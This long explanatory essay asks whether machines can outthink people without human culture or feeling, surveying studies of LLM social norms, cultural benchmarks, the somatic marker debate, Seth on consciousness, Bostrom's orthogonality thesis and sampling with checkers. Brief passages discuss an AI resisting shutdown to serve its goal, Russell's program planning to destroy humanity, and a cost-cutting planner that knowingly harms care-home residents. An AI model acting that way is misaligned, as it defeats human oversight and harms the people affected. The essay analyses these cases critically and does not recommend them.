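All four models rated kissing at the movies too high and mumbling there too low. Films and novels may make the kissing seem more welcome than it is to the people in the next row. Mumbling sounds bad in general but is the most considerate way to talk during a film. For reading in church, the researchers suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the model treated reading as a private distraction. Across all the scenarios, the four models' errors tended to go in the same direction.

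Strimling and colleagues think such errors may show the limits of learning norms from text, though they call this speculative. Some of the errors may only reflect how short the descriptions were. "Run at a football game", for instance, could refer to a player or a spectator. Learning from text also doesn't always lead to GPT-4.5's mistake of rating reading in church too low, since GPT-5 also learned from text and rated it 1.62 points too high.

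### Norms in ninety societies

American norms are an easy case for a model trained on so much American writing. Three of the same researchers later tried a much harder one, the norms of 90 societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party. Their human data came from the survey in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), in which 25,422 people rated the scenarios from −2.5 to 2.5.

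A model can get the size of cultural differences wrong, or it can get the pattern wrong, meaning which societies are stricter. For size, the researchers calculated

compression = spread of the model's estimates across societies / spread of the survey averages across societies

where spread is the standard deviation. For the pattern, they used the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages. Suppose people in three countries give eating on a bus average ratings of −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has a perfect correlation of 1, but its compression is 0.4, because it makes the countries look too alike. A model that estimates 1, 0 and −1 gets the size exactly right and the pattern backwards.

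The four models did poorly on both measures. Compression was between 0.43 and 0.49, so they estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size, and the correlations averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. But within any one society, the correlation between estimates and ratings averaged at least 0.83. The models were good at judging which behaviour suits which situation, which is mostly similar everywhere, but very poor at judging how one society differs from another. None of them recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic.

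The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on talking and reading a newspaper. The researchers suggest this is because people write more about cultural differences when they find the behaviour vulgar. A traveller may well warn others not to kiss in public in some country, but few would mention how people there feel about reading a newspaper. This fits the earlier doubt about tacit knowledge, that LLMs learn least about what people have no reason to write down. The explanation is tentative because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

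When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, was closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. These default answers were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, so they reflected how the models portray Americans rather than what Americans said.

Asking in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in spread. The models evidently had some knowledge that was hard to get at in English. In a smaller test with four societies, the extra spread brought two of the models closer to the real differences but not the other two.

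The models also had trouble estimating how norms had changed over time. The researchers asked them how people would have rated 120 of the scenarios twenty years earlier, and compared the answers with a survey from that period. Always guessing that a norm had loosened would have been right about the direction of change 56% of the time. Gemini was right 65% of the time, and the other three models between 46% and 52%.

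The survey samples were not representative, and on average 70% of the respondents were students. This explains little of the error, because GPT-5's correlation with the students' ratings was only 0.30 even when the researchers asked it about students in particular. A bigger problem with using the study as evidence against AI is that nobody asked people to estimate the norms of all 90 societies. Most Americans would probably do badly on Rwanda too. But for a task in Rwanda, AI should be compared with Rwandans, who know their own society well and don't need to know the other 89.

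### Recognising a custom and explaining it

Knowing a culture also includes knowing everyday facts about the society, and LLMs seem to do much better on these when they can choose an answer than when they have to write one. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) organised a contest, *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, with questions such as what schoolchildren in a given country most often eat as a snack. Native speakers supplied the answers. On the newly collected questions, GPT-4.1 averaged about 93% when choosing from four options taken from different countries or regions, and 59.5% when writing a short answer. Its short answers about Singapore in English were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for Morocco in Moroccan Arabic. Asking about Morocco in English raised the score only to 43.4%.

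Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A short answer counted only if it matched one that the native speakers had given, apart from small differences in word form. When one team had people mark its Persian answers, its score was 18 percentage points higher. Some teams got perfect or near-perfect scores on an older set of questions, public since 2024, but the organisers suspect that newer models had trained on it, so they reported the new questions separately.

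Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, studied a single culture in more depth. About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. The researchers worked with native speakers to write 296 questions on topics such as proverbs, funerals and what it means when a kola nut breaks into exactly five pieces. They asked each question first with four options and then without them, which required the model to explain the answer in two to four sentences. A linguist who is a native speaker marked the explanations for 59 of the questions.

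On those 59, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. GPT-4o mini scored 87.0% and 2.3%. None of the other six models exceeded 4.5% on explanations, including AfriqueQwen 14B, which its developers had trained on African data. Most models did no better when the researchers asked in English, so translation was not the main problem.

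One question shows how a model could choose correctly without knowing much. It concerns an Igbo proverb that means people share resources first in the extended family and then in the household. One wrong option was that people must divide resources into strictly equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A reader who had never heard of the Igbo could guess that a village proverb would not mean that.

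The eight models were fairly old and mostly small, and only one person marked the explanations. Gemini 2.0 Flash did far better than the rest, and it explained the customs better in Igbo than in English, so newer and larger models may well do better still. Gemini 2.0 Flash also marked the other models' answers. Its marks agreed closely with the linguist's on the quality of the language, but were much too high on the accuracy of the cultural content. This casts some doubt on every test of cultural knowledge in which one LLM marks another.

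### Norms that people signal but do not state

In a conversation, people seldom announce which norms they live by. A patient might mention that her uncle is coming to the appointment because he decides such things in her family. A good doctor would remember this when discussing treatment. Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, tested whether LLMs do so. They invented 60 patients from six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. To avoid treating everyone from a culture as alike, they decided at random whether each patient held each of its values, and calculated

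m = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k

where each v is +1 if the patient holds a value behind a certain norm and −1 if not. The patient follows the norm if m is above 0, avoids it if m is below 0, and is neutral if m is 0. Hesitating to ask a doctor questions, for example, depends on respect for authority and on politeness. An Afghan patient who holds both values hesitates, one who holds neither asks freely, and one who holds only one of them is neutral.

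The models read 18 earlier conversations with a patient and then answered health questions taken from real forums. GPT-5.2 hardly adapted to the patient, whether she followed a cultural norm or avoided it. It gave the recommended kind of answer 6.5% of the time for norms that the patient followed and 51.7% of the time for norms that she avoided, but the second figure was already 47.3% without the earlier conversations. A standard answer is written for a patient who makes her own decisions, so it also suits someone who has rejected the tradition of deferring to an uncle.

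Failing to pick up hints was only part of the problem. Even when the researchers told GPT-5.2 outright which norms the patient followed, it gave the recommended kind of answer for only 22.2% of them. The test may also have been too strict, since a sensible doctor wouldn't mention the uncle in reply to every question about a rash. GPT-5.2 itself wrote the conversations, listed what a good answer should include and marked the answers, and two human markers agreed with its verdicts only 64% and 62% of the time.

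A culture also includes disagreement. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, measured this with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that works out a group's shared answers from how far its members agree with one another. The researchers compute the correlation between every pair of respondents and arrange the results in a table. From the table they extract its eigenvalues, numbers that measure how much of the agreement each of several separate patterns accounts for. The strength of the consensus is the share of the largest:

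VE = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)

For three respondents whose answers all have the same correlation r with one another, where r is between 0 and 1, VE is (1 + 2r) / 3. VE is 1 if they answer identically (r = 1), 0.67 if r is 0.5, and 0.33 if their answers are unrelated (r = 0), which is the lowest possible value for three people.

One study compared people's answers to the World Values Survey in ten countries with those of ten LLMs, mostly older open models, told to answer as someone from each country would. On corruption, the models' consensus matched the people's on at least 80% of the questions, but the models agreed among themselves more than people did. On science and technology, the models also agreed among themselves more than people did, but their consensus matched the people's on fewer than half of the questions. In countries with little ethnic diversity, the models agreed among themselves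 far less than people did about happiness. Part of the models' extra agreement on other topics may come from the method, because each model answered under six different prompts and its six answers were likely to be similar.

Someone who relied on such models to learn what Peruvians think would often find less disagreement than a journalist would hear from three Peruvian acquaintances, and would sometimes get a wrong answer.

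### Living by a culture's norms

A person who belongs to a community knows its norms and has to live with the consequences of breaking them. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term metanorms for expectations about who will enforce a norm and how, for instance by shaming someone in public. An LLM can learn from text that a man who insults his host will get no more invitations, but it can't suffer that consequence itself because it doesn't receive invitations.

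Being an outsider to human culture may have little effect on how well an AI performs. Interpreters and foreign doctors often do good work in cultures that aren't their own. An outsider can even have an advantage, for example when mediating between two families who each suspect everyone in the village of taking the other's side.

Belonging to a community matters more where the result depends on who produces it. Villagers may accept a ruling from an elder who will have to live beside both families, and reject the same ruling from a visitor. An AI has the same difficulty as the visitor, however well it knows local custom. This limits what machines can achieve, but the limit comes from people's attitudes, which can change, rather than from how well the machine thinks.

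### Libraries, markets and language models

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that an LLM is a technology of this kind, not a developing mind. Critics who say that machines lack culture usually picture an LLM as a mind that grew up without it, which the four consider a category error, like treating a library as a mind.

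Some researchers compare LLMs to two kinds of earlier invention. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, let people use what others have learned. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, condense what millions of people know and want into something simple enough to act on. An LLM does both; someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants and the work of the people who rated the model's answers during training.

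If they are right, the critics' first premise needs to be split into a claim about cultural knowledge and a claim about membership in a culture. An LLM has plenty of cultural knowledge, since it consists largely of a condensed version of what people have written, but it isn't a member of a culture, just as a library isn't a member of the community whose books it holds.

Researchers on complex systems call this kind of condensed version a coarse-graining, a description that drops most of the detail and keeps what matters for some purpose. The price of coffee is an example. A buyer who sees that coffee has become more expensive can switch to tea without knowing that frost killed the crop. But nobody can tell from the price alone whether the cause was frost or a dock strike. LLMs also have to leave things out. A model with 100 billion weights and ten trillion tokens of training text has one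 weight for every hundred tokens, so it can't store all of that text.

Farrell and colleagues point out that such models tend to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. The loss formula for predicting the next word shows why. Suppose guests bring presents in 99 of every 100 passages about weddings and cash in the other one, and nothing else in the passages distinguishes the two customs. The network minimizes its average loss by giving "presents" a probability of 0.99 and "cash" 0.01. The loss is then 0.01 on the common passages and 4.61 on the rare ones, an average of 0.056. If the network gave both words a probability of 0.5, the average would be 0.69. Training therefore pushes the network towards an answer that is nearly always wrong for weddings where guests bring cash.

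Real passages contain clues, such as the name of a country, and a network can learn to use them. But it gets little training on a country that seldom appears in the text, and getting that country right hardly lowers its average error. This could explain much of what Eriksson and colleagues found, though they can't tell how much was due to missing knowledge and how much to questions that didn't elicit what the models knew. Developers could add more text from neglected societies, but this would help only with customs that somebody has written about.

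Models with this bias may also change the cultures they draw on. If millions of people ask a few models how to write a condolence letter, their letters could become more alike. Farrell and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Max Weber's fear that markets and bureaucracies would make life more uniform. They also cite John Stuart Mill's more hopeful view that trade would acquaint people with other ways of living. They suggest having models with different perspectives debate one another.

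Someone can call LLMs a technology and still think they are powerful. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), Farrell builds on an essay in which Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems for processing information. Farrell stresses that these systems have remade human life over two centuries without intentions of their own. A market can process far more facts than any official could, and no one thinks it needs feelings to do so. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes such systems, but they are further evidence that a process can outperform people without thinking as they do.

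### Systems that act on their own

The comparison with a library becomes less convincing once a system acts on its own and discovers things nobody knew. Farrell and colleagues say an intelligent agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, builds new models of that world, revises them as evidence comes in, and designs new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do all this one day, since brains do, but in March 2025 they thought every existing system was very far from it. They also said more data and computing power would not turn large models into agents.

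An LLM in a harness, the software that carries out its actions, now meets some of these criteria. When it corrects a program after reading an error message, it acts on something outside itself and revises its view based on evidence, which a card catalogue cannot do. The article treats large models and systems that act as separate, but developers now build such systems from large models. People still set the system's goals, however, and what it learns in one task is often lost before the next unless it keeps notes.

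New results also make it harder to compare AI models to libraries, which contain only what people have already written. An OpenAI model, for example, disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. Farrell and colleagues could answer that a good cultural technology should do this. They expected large models to find connections in human knowledge that no single person can see, and print and scientific journals also helped people make discoveries. But mathematicians who used print and journals still had to produce the proofs themselves, and in this case the model produced the proof.

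The result also adds to culture, at least in mathematics, where other people can check a proof, teach it and build on it. Manners and slang are different, because a new greeting becomes part of a culture only if people adopt it, and no computer can check that in advance.

Farrell and colleagues could still call a system like this a "cultural technology", since its abilities come from what people have written. But the name would then describe only where the abilities came from, not how far they go, so it would give no reason to expect people to stay ahead.

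## Whether thinking well requires feeling

A market processes information without feeling anything, but critics would say that it doesn't think, and that a machine without sentience won't either. They say machines lack human context, culture and sentience, and sentience looks the hardest of these to supply. More text can teach a model about a culture, and cameras can give it information about its surroundings, but neither obviously gives it experiences.

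Sentience and intelligence are different properties. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth says intelligence is about what a system can do, while a system is conscious if being that system feels like something. An ant that learns its way home across a desert shows some intelligence, whether or not it feels anything. Seth avoids the word "sentience" because some researchers use it to mean only responsiveness, but the critics use it to mean something close to what he calls consciousness.

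Some critics define intelligence so that it includes experience. *Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2024 essay on Oxford University Press's blog, argues that intelligence relies on embodied experience and that no machine will ever have it. The essay also grants that faster, more complex computation could be dangerous, so we can learn little from its conclusion about what machines will be able to do.

A better argument is that feeling is useful. It might give people goals, since someone who wanted nothing would have no reason to think about anything. It might help them notice what is relevant, as when a buyer who feels uneasy about a contract rereads the small print. It might also make people care about one another. If nothing else can do these things, a machine without feelings will do worse at some tasks, however much it knows.

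### Jefferson's sonnet

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made the classic statement of the objection from consciousness in a lecture in June 1949. He said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He accepted that a machine might signal pleasure, which he called "an easy contrivance", but said it could not feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves burned out. He argued against machine thought again in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a discussion with Turing and others.

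Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected Jefferson to accept a test like an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil has understood a subject or just memorised it. In Turing's example, a machine has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

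This reply works well against anyone who thinks only inside knowledge counts, but it doesn't show that a machine that passes the exam has feelings. People judge one another's feelings partly by their similar bodies and histories. An LLM has also trained on many descriptions of grief, so it would probably write well about grief whether or not it felt any. Turing said there was a mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before finding out whether a machine could do well in his game.

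Jefferson's word "because" adds a claim that researchers can test, at least in people. If emotions help produce good work, people who lose part of their emotional life should do some things worse.

### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. They scored normally on standard tests of intelligence, memory, language and logic. Yet they had trouble planning a working day, picked unsuitable friends and business partners, and lost money and social standing. They also showed little emotion in situations that would have moved them before the damage.

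Damasio proposed that they had lost what he called somatic markers, signals that link a kind of situation to the bodily state that went with it in the past. Suppose a man once lost his savings to a charming business partner. When he meets another charmer, his brain partly recreates what he felt in his body when he lost the money, such as a tight stomach. This marks the partnership as bad, and he drops the idea or looks harder at it. Without markers, all the options look about equally good, and he has to reason through every one, which is slow and may leave out what he learned last time. His stomach doesn't have to tighten for this to work, because the brain can imitate the bodily state in what Damasio called an "as if" loop.

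His group tested the idea with a card game now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players get a loan of $2,000 in play money and take cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the players the odds, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings per card | $100 | $50 |
| Winnings from ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
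| Penalties in ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result of ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Someone who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the loan. The 44 healthy players sampled all the decks, gradually moved to C and D, and came out ahead. The six patients kept returning to A and B until they had to borrow more.

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating. Healthy players began to sweat in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients sweated when they lost money, but not before they took a card. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players favoured the good decks before they could say which decks were good. The researchers concluded that without such unconscious biases, knowledge may not be enough for good decisions.

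### Objections to the gambling task

Players may simply have known more than they said. The original researchers had interrupted the game to ask broad questions, such as what players knew about what was going on. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the one deck they would keep if they could use no other. From the answers they calculated what each player should expect from a card:

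expected result = w − (k / 10) × L

Here w is the winnings per card, k is the number of cards in ten that carry a penalty, and L is the average penalty. A player who says that deck B pays $100 per card and carries a $1,250 penalty once in ten cards should expect 100 − 125 = −$25 per card. At every interruption, most players knew enough to favour one of the decks that had done best for them so far. They showed this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it, so their good choices could be explained without unconscious signals.

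The sweating is ambiguous too, because players may have been reacting to uncertainty. In the original game, the results of the bad decks also varied more than those of the good decks. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment that reversed this. Players then sweated more before taking cards from the good decks, but still preferred them.

The patients may have failed for a simpler reason, which is that they had trouble giving up a choice that had worked earlier. Deck B pays $100 nine times before its first penalty, so it looks good at first and players have to switch away from it later. In another experiment that Maia and McClelland describe, researchers reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients then did about as well as healthy people.

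In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) answered that changing course requires an emotional stop signal. They also pointed out that several patients had worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. In their view, emotion helps turn knowledge into action, whether or not the knowledge is conscious. This defence is somewhat persuasive, but it gives up the most striking claim made for the task, that people's bodies react to the bad decks before they know which decks are bad.

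Later studies found weak effects. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of healthy players. The correlation between sweating before a choice and doing well was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in performance. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was even smaller. Both figures may be too high, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Healthy players don't always avoid the bad decks either. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* cites a growing number of studies in which they preferred deck B, one of the bad decks.

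Colombetti's *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* separates two claims that often share a name. One is that people need bodily states to make any decision, and the other is that bodily states only help people anticipate long-term results. The critics' case against AI depends on something like the first claim, but the gambling task gives it little support, because the patients had no trouble choosing cards. Emotion can also make decisions worse. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that these patients make better decisions than healthy people on certain tasks.

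### Signals that do the work of feelings

Even if Damasio is right about the patients, a machine may need only a state that serves the same function as a feeling. Pain keeps a person from putting weight on a broken ankle. A robot can stop using a damaged leg when a strain sensor's reading passes a threshold, and this protects the leg just as well whether or not the robot feels pain.

Damasio held that somatic markers can steer attention and choice without anyone feeling them, and that people make many daily decisions without feelings. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (Verweij, Senior and colleagues, 2015) uses a definition of emotion as the process by which the brain computes the value of a stimulus, and treats feelings as emotions strong enough to be noticed. If the useful part is computing a value, a computer can presumably do it. But Damasio assumed a working self and consciousness,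 so he wasn't claiming that a wholly unconscious being could decide as people do.

A very simple program can learn the gambling task. Each time it takes a card, it updates the value of that deck:

new value = old value + (latest result − old value) / n

where n is the number of cards it has taken from the deck. After nine wins from deck B, the value is $100. The tenth card wins $100 and costs $1,250, a result of −$1,150, so the value falls to 100 + (−1,150 − 100)/10 = −$25. Ten cards from deck C or D give a value of +$25, and a program that tries all the decks and then picks the highest value will end up with the good ones.

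If n always equals 1, the program keeps only the latest result, so one more win from deck B after the big loss brings the deck's value back to $100. Bechara and colleagues cite an analysis in which the patients behaved rather like this, choosing by the most recent outcome instead of all past outcomes. This version of the program repeats its mistakes while the other plays well, although neither feels anything.

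Card games are an easy case because they give their results in dollars. Choosing a friend produces no score, and the consequences may take years to appear. A machine would have to learn from sparse and doubtful evidence which choices turn out well. Feelings may help people do this in ways that engineers don't yet know how to replace. That would be a reason to expect slower progress in such fields, but it wouldn't show that feelings are necessary.

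The philosopher David Chalmers is known for arguing that consciousness needs an explanation beyond what the brain does. He asks readers to imagine a "zombie", a creature physically identical to a person that behaves the same way but has no experiences. He doesn't believe zombies exist, and he thinks a silicon system organised exactly like a brain would be conscious. In a 2010 paper on superintelligence, he argued that objections like Searle's Chinese room show at most that machines lack some inner property, which leaves open what they can do. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also sets consciousness aside.

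Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the point with a thought experiment in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose you study a program and find that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity. Someone then tells you that the program will also be conscious when it runs. Russell says this shouldn't change your prediction at all, because the danger comes from the program's competence. In this example you can already tell what the program will do, so it can't rule out that some abilities are hard to build without consciousness. But it does show why someone forecasting a machine's behaviour would look at its abilities first.

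### Whether consciousness depends on life

Seth doubts that ordinary computers will ever be conscious. He thinks people expect them to be partly because they believe language makes humans special, and so assume that a machine which talks must have an inner life. He dislikes the word "hallucinate" for an LLM's false statements, because a hallucination is an experience. He prefers "confabulate", which means making things up without realising it.

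AI on today's hardware can be conscious only if computational functionalism is true. This is the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the computer is made of. Seth argues that brains give little reason to believe it. A laptop's software can move to another laptop unchanged, but a brain's activity alters its wiring, chemicals spread between its cells, and every neuron has to keep itself alive. A brain's function may therefore be inseparable from its physical makeup. The same is true of some electronic circuits. Seth describes an experimenter whose computer-designed circuits sometimes worked only in a particular layout or at a particular room temperature.

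He also distinguishes simulating a process from producing it. As he puts it, "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." A simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation, but consciousness may be more like rain or digestion.

Seth's positive case starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Some of those signals come from inside the body, including the heart and gut. The brain uses these mainly to keep the body within safe limits, such as by changing heart rate or prompting the person to eat. Seth suggests that emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside, which would explain why they feel good or bad. If so, feeling arose from the need to stay alive, and a machine without that need may not feel anything. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and he thinks artificial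 consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

Seth's view supports the critics' first premise, that machines lack sentience, but not the second, that outthinking people requires it. He says that because intelligence is about doing, a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may count as real intelligence. Computers, for example, play chess without a humanlike understanding of the game. He leaves open that some forms of intelligence may depend on biological processes that no computer can imitate well enough. This could be a real limit, but he doesn't identify a task that machines will never master.

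Seth repeated his case in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay published in January 2026, and researchers remain divided. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner values Seth's approach but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to Seth's use of theories of prediction to rule out artificial consciousness. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* contrasts him with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who hold that life is computational. If they are right, the line between living things and computers is much less sharp than Seth's argument requires, though they don't claim that AI can be conscious.

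In *Richard Dawkins' chatbot isn't conscious*, Seth disagreed with the biologist Richard Dawkins over whether Claude is conscious, and called the chatbot "just all talk". What a chatbot says about its feelings is poor evidence either way, since LLMs learn to write like people who have feelings and developers can train them to affirm or deny having any. Some researchers instead compare a system's design with what theories of consciousness require. Seth notes that an influential 2023 review that did this, led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, assumes computational functionalism, so it can't persuade anyone who rejects that view. Seth himself says that a definitive answer isn't currently possible, as there is no agreement on what is sufficient for consciousness.

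### Goals without feelings

People usually pursue things because they want them, and wanting is something they feel. But a chess program pursues checkmate without, as far as anyone can tell, wanting to win. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalises this in its orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A superintelligence could in principle devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

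Such a machine could also have an interest in survival without fearing death. It cannot finish counting if someone switches it off, so staying on serves its goal. Bostrom compares intermediate goals like this to filing a tax return, which people do without any natural drive to.

Bostrom says "more or less any" goal because there are exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, adds that he answers some objections by supposing that an agent's final goals are so stable and overwhelming that everything else it does serves them.

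Some object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly good and be moved to pursue it. Bostrom cites the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but he doesn't rely on it. Even if moral knowledge does motivate, a strong enough desire could override it, or a machine could be a superb planner and lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and so would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man could still plan his week flawlessly.

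Bostrom can say this because he defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Someone who thinks intelligence includes choosing worthwhile goals will object that this definition assumes his conclusion, and his own 1998 definition of superintelligence included "general wisdom". But a planner that is very good at achieving bad goals would be just as effective whether or not we called it intelligent.

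The thesis is also a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. Developers train LLMs on human writing and on people's ratings of their answers, so the goals of such systems are hardly random. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He starts with AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses whatever actions promise the most reward and would need unlimited computing power, then argues that agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible too. This is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but not how often training will produce bad ones, which is a practical question.

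### Knowing what hurts people and caring about it

Damasio's patients could still recall the rules of social life in the laboratory, but this knowledge did little to guide their behaviour. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults whose prefrontal damage dated from before they were 16 months old. They too had normal basic cognitive abilities and severely impaired social behaviour. Unlike Damasio's patients, who were injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions, which suggests that they had never properly learned the rules. Emotion may therefore help people learn such rules as well as follow them, though the study covers only two patients and brain damage can impair more than emotion. Damasio's patients are better evidence that someone can understand what is expected of them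 without being moved by it.

The same gap could exist in a machine. GPT-4.5 predicted very accurately what Americans find rude, and a model can learn from text what causes pain, but neither ability gives it a motive to avoid hurting anyone. Sympathy supplies part of that motive in people, so the developers of a machine without feelings would have to supply all of it through training, and its supervisors couldn't count on sympathy to keep it from doing harm.

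Turing made a similar point about the complaint that no machine would enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought it would be idiotic to build one that did, but that the lack mattered because it would make friendliness between people and machines harder. This could affect results in work where people want the other party to feel something. For example, a widow may get little comfort from a machine's condolences, however well worded, if she thinks nobody feels them.

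Sentience wouldn't guarantee kindness, since cruel people have feelings too. The orthogonality thesis allows for good goals as well as bad ones, so a machine that felt nothing could still reliably protect people if its training had given it that aim. Without that aim, it might reason very well and still make terrible decisions. A system told only to cut a care home's costs could work out that having one fewer nurse at night would save the most money, correctly predict that some residents would lie awake in pain, and recommend the cut.

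## How machines can surpass people without thinking like them

A planner like the one in the care home may feel nothing and still find cheaper rosters than any human manager, and it needn't search the way a manager does. An experienced manager thinks of a few sensible rosters and chooses one, while a computer can produce ten thousand, most of them bad, and keep the best, provided it has some way to tell which one that is. Methods of this kind have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. They also help explain why AI systems are far ahead of people at some kinds of work and behind at others.

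### Many attempts and a good checker

In its simplest form, the method goes like this:

1. A model writes many attempts at a problem.
2. A checker tests each attempt. For a program, it can run the code and compare the output with the right answer. For a proof, it can be Lean, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.
3. The system throws away the attempts that fail.
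4. Developers train the model on the attempts that pass, which makes similar attempts more likely next time.
5. Many copies of the model do all this at once.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.001, the chances are:

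| Attempts (n) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A person who failed at a task 999 times out of 1,000 would seem hopeless at it, but if 10,000 copies of an equally weak model try it, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The failed attempts use only computing time.

Training a model on its successful attempts raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success falls from about 4,600 to about 460. DeepSeek's R1-Zero got much better at competition mathematics in roughly this way, by learning from which of its own answers were right.

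The method still needs a model good enough to succeed occasionally. A proof 1,000 tokens long, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about one chance in 10^4,699 of matching a given correct proof, and no feasible number of copies could make up for that. A model does better because it has learned from mathematicians' writing which steps are worth trying. The method therefore depends heavily on human culture, though the machine doesn't have to be part of that culture.

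The attempts also have to differ. Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, and there may be some problems that none of them can solve. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%.

### When the checker makes mistakes

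An unreliable checker quickly uses up the advantage of making many attempts. Let f be the probability that it passes a wrong attempt, and suppose it always passes a right one. The share of passed attempts that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p at 0.001 and 10,000 attempts, about ten attempts are right. What the checker lets through along with them depends on f:

| Wrong attempts that the checker passes | Right attempts passed | Wrong attempts passed | Share of passed attempts that are right |
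|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 999 | 1% |

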